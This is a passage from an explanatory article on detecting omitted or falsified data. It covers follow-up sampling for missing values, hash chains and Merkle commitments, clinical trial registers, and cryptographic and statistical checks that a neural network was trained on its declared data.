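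In California, 6.0% of the nurses who replied the first time were men, compared with 10.6% in the follow-up sample, but the two groups rated their hospitals almost identically. A difference in who replies therefore doesn't show that the answers of interest are biased, and only the follow-up could show whether they were. For the hospital ratings, however, the combined estimate had more than four times the error of the original one, because a small follow-up sample had to represent most of the nurses and there was no bias to remove.

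Smith says researchers rarely use the method because whatever stopped people from replying the first time tends to stop them again, and because survey teams prefer to spend their money on a larger first sample.

### When the follow-up fails too

*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which follow-up recovers the full distribution. Every missing value must have some chance of being filled in, and among incomplete rows with the same visible values, that chance must not depend on the missing value itself.

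The second condition can easily fail if the modeller telephones the workers, because those who are seriously ill may not answer. Levis and colleagues point out that reading medical charts doesn't need the patient's cooperation, so it is less likely to fail selectively. The recovered value must also match what the original column would have shown. A worker's memory of an illness five years ago may differ from what the factory doctor recorded at the time.

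When some follow-ups fail, the statistician can apply worst-case bounds to those entries alone. Suppose she draws 100 of the 600 gaps and recovers 80, all of them matches. Ignoring sampling error, between 80% and 100% of the hidden entries match, so the correlation is between 0.36 and 0.6. Without the follow-up, the range was −0.6 to 0.6. Coppock and colleagues tried this in an experiment with 1,980 people, of whom 536 didn't finish a second survey. They drew 100 of the 536 and offered them four dollars instead of one, and 72 answered. On a scale from 0 to 6, this narrowed the range for the treatment's effect from 3.25 points to 0.91, but the range still included zero.

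#### Follow-up through the same supplier

A supplier who runs the follow-up on missing values can invent the answers unless the values are signed. If they are signed, the supplier can only provide the true values or refuse. Under the original attack, revealing hidden values would not help the supplier, because every hidden entry contradicts the false model.

An adversary who expects a follow-up can prepare for it by hiding more. Suppose the manufacturer hides 700 matching entries and 100 mixed ones, which still leaves no link among the 200 complete rows. A random draw of 80 gaps then contains about 70 matches and 10 mixed pairs. The manufacturer returns the 10 mixed pairs and 10 of the matches, and reports that the other 60 files are lost. Half of the returned values match, as the false model predicts, so a modeller who trusts them confirms the wrong answer. Applying worst-case bounds to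 the 60 lost files puts the modeller back at −0.6 to 0.6. Getting the values directly from the clinic or the measuring device is much better.

The statistician should also ignore values from outside the follow-up sample. Demnati, in *Extending Hansen and Hurwitz's Approach for Nonresponse in Sample Survey*, quotes a rule from the 1946 paper: once the interviews have begun, researchers must discard late replies from people outside that sample, because including them would bring back the original bias. Demnati adds that in practice every study includes them. If the manufacturer produces fifty more illness records that weren't in the draw, the statistician should leave them out of the estimate.

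### Proving that the table is complete

The statistician can follow up on missing data only if there is a visible gap. If the manufacturer deletes 600 rows instead of blanking entries in them, the statistician receives 400 complete rows, all with valid signatures, and has no gaps to follow up.

The simplest remedy is for the device to number its records and sign each number along with the data. A jump from 212 to 214 then exposes a missing record. But if the manufacturer withholds the last 50 records, the numbering just ends earlier, so the modeller also needs a signed final count.

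A hash chain gives more protection because each record includes a fingerprint of the record before it, so removing or changing a record breaks every later link. The fingerprint is a short value computed by a hash function, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. A supplier who holds the signing key could rebuild the chain undetected unless an outsider already has a copy of the latest fingerprint.

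A Merkle tree lets the supplier prove facts about single records without showing the rest. The supplier hashes each record to get a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats until one fingerprint, the root, is left. Once an outsider holds the root and the number of records, the supplier is committed to the whole table. To prove that a given record is in the table, the supplier needs to reveal only about ten other fingerprints for a table of 1,000 records, or about twenty for a million.

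| Safeguard | What it exposes | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on each record | Altered or invented records | Any withheld record |
| Signed sequence numbers | Records missing from the middle | Records missing from the end |
| Hash chain, with the latest fingerprint held outside | Any record removed or changed since | Anything left out before it entered the chain |
| Merkle root and record count held outside | The same, and the supplier can reveal records one at a time | Anything left out before the root |

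Such methods can also work when a user requests only part of a table. *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing* (2005) introduced a scheme for a user who asks an untrusted publisher for all the records in some range. The user can check that the results are genuine and that none is missing. One way to do this is to sort the records before committing to them. The publisher then returns the matching records and the nearest one on either side, with a proof that all of these are consecutive in the sorted order.

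The supplier should commit to each cell separately so that the modeller can check individual cells. An illness entry can only be yes or no, so anyone could hash both answers and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each cell before hashing it prevents this. The modeller can then choose cells at random and ask the supplier to open them. The supplier may refuse, but the modeller will see each refusal, and the supplier can't reveal a value different from the one it committed to.

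#### What happened before the commitment

If the manufacturer drops 600 rows and then computes the root, the remaining 400 pass every check. Choosing which rows to drop is harder if the manufacturer commits before it knows what the statistician will study, but it can easily foresee that illness among solvent workers could be a problem.

Committing in stages helps more. If an outsider receives the root for the staff list and the solvent column before anyone has fallen ill, every worker on the list must later have an illness entry or a visible gap. The manufacturer can still blank entries, but it can't remove a worker from the list without being detected.

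The computing costs almost nothing. The main expenses are devices with protected keys and finding an outsider to hold the fingerprints from the start. It is too late to do this for old records, and a commitment can't cover an illness that the factory doctor never wrote down.

### Registers that make omissions visible

In medicine, public trial registers play the role of the staff list. Researchers register a clinical trial, and the main outcome they intend to measure, before the results exist. Anyone can then see if the results never appear or if the published paper features a different outcome. The largest register, ClinicalTrials.gov, dates from 2000 (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022, *Update on the clinical trial landscape*).

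*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials published before and after the ClinicalTrials.gov registry opened in 2000. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A significant benefit on the main outcome appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

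That perfect split makes it hard to separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. A benefit is harder to show when a drug is compared with another effective treatment, but Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials were no more likely to make such comparisons. Companies may instead have had fewer good heart drugs to test.

The later trials provide more direct evidence. Twelve of the 25 found significant benefits on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, and if none of these twelve trials was among the two that succeeded on their main outcome, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a benefit, almost the same as the 57% before 2000. Every figure in those reports would have been true. Some of the twelve benefits may be chance findings, since a trial that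 measures many outcomes will usually find a significant result on at least one.

The study also shows how useful an independent list of trials can be. The researchers started from the funder's grant databases instead of journals, so they could see that 10 of the 84 trials they looked for had no published results.

Registering a trial takes little effort, but many researchers don't do it. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. It sampled published trials, so it couldn't count those that researchers neither registered nor published. Registering a trial also doesn't stop someone from dropping individual patients. To detect that, readers need a diagram that accounts for the participants at every stage. Such a diagram appeared in 14 of the 25 later trials, compared with 5 of the 30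 earlier ones.

### Checking what a neural network learned from

The developer of a neural network can publish a list of training data and then train on only part of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces ways to catch this. The developer gives a trusted checker the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved during training.

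The developer first hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash as the seed for the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document would give a completely different order, so the developer can't finish training and then look for another dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The next step uses a temporary effect of training. Between two checkpoints, a network's predictions improve more on the documents it trained on than on similar documents it has never seen. The checker measures this improvement for a sample of the declared documents and for a set of unseen ones, then finds the level that 10% of the unseen documents fall below. Suppose only 1% of the declared documents would fall below that level if the developer had trained on all of them. If the developer skipped half, the share would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Dividing this by the 10% for unseen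 documents gives 0.55, an upper limit on the share that the developer skipped.

The researchers tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing from a training segment. By sampling 1% of the data, they could consistently tell even small omissions from honest training. The new tests took about 1.3% as much computing as the training. The result is only an upper limit, so the checker has to rerun a suspicious segment to confirm that something is missing, which takes more computing.

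Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a difference of a few documents. If a developer declared the 120 solvent documents from the earlier example but left them out of training, a 1% sample would include about one of them. The method also can't reliably detect small amounts of undeclared extra data, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

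#### Logging every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records each weight update in a signed hash chain, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. The system then reruns a random 1% of the updates. If the developer cheats in 100 updates, the chance that none of them is rerun is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%, and with 500 it is below 1%. In tests, the system detected added, removed and substituted data much more reliably than the method of Choi and colleagues.

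On a model with two billion parameters, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and it is secure only if the developer can't copy or alter that program. Cheating in a single update would still usually go unnoticed.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed dataset produced a given model without revealing either. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees to model tabular data. Proving the training of a neural network is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 18,000 steps would take more than six months to prove.

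In a method from Liang and colleagues that takes less computation, the developer proves how well the finished model scores on test texts. The developer commits to the model before an auditor picks the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. However, the auditor can't tell from the score which documents the model learned from.

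#### Data that the developer never declared

Even a perfect proof of training covers only what happens after the dataset is declared. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal based on hashing, acknowledges that its approach guarantees only that the developer used the data provided. If someone removed the 120 solvent documents before the developer hashed the dataset, every method above would accept the result.

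To find that omission, an auditor needs an independent list of documents. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and weights, and auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on them. An auditor could ask how many documents about the solvent the dataset contains, and how many of those report harm. If a library index lists 200 such documents, 160 of them reporting harm, and the developer's proof shows only 80, with 40 reporting harm, the auditor knows which documents to ask about.
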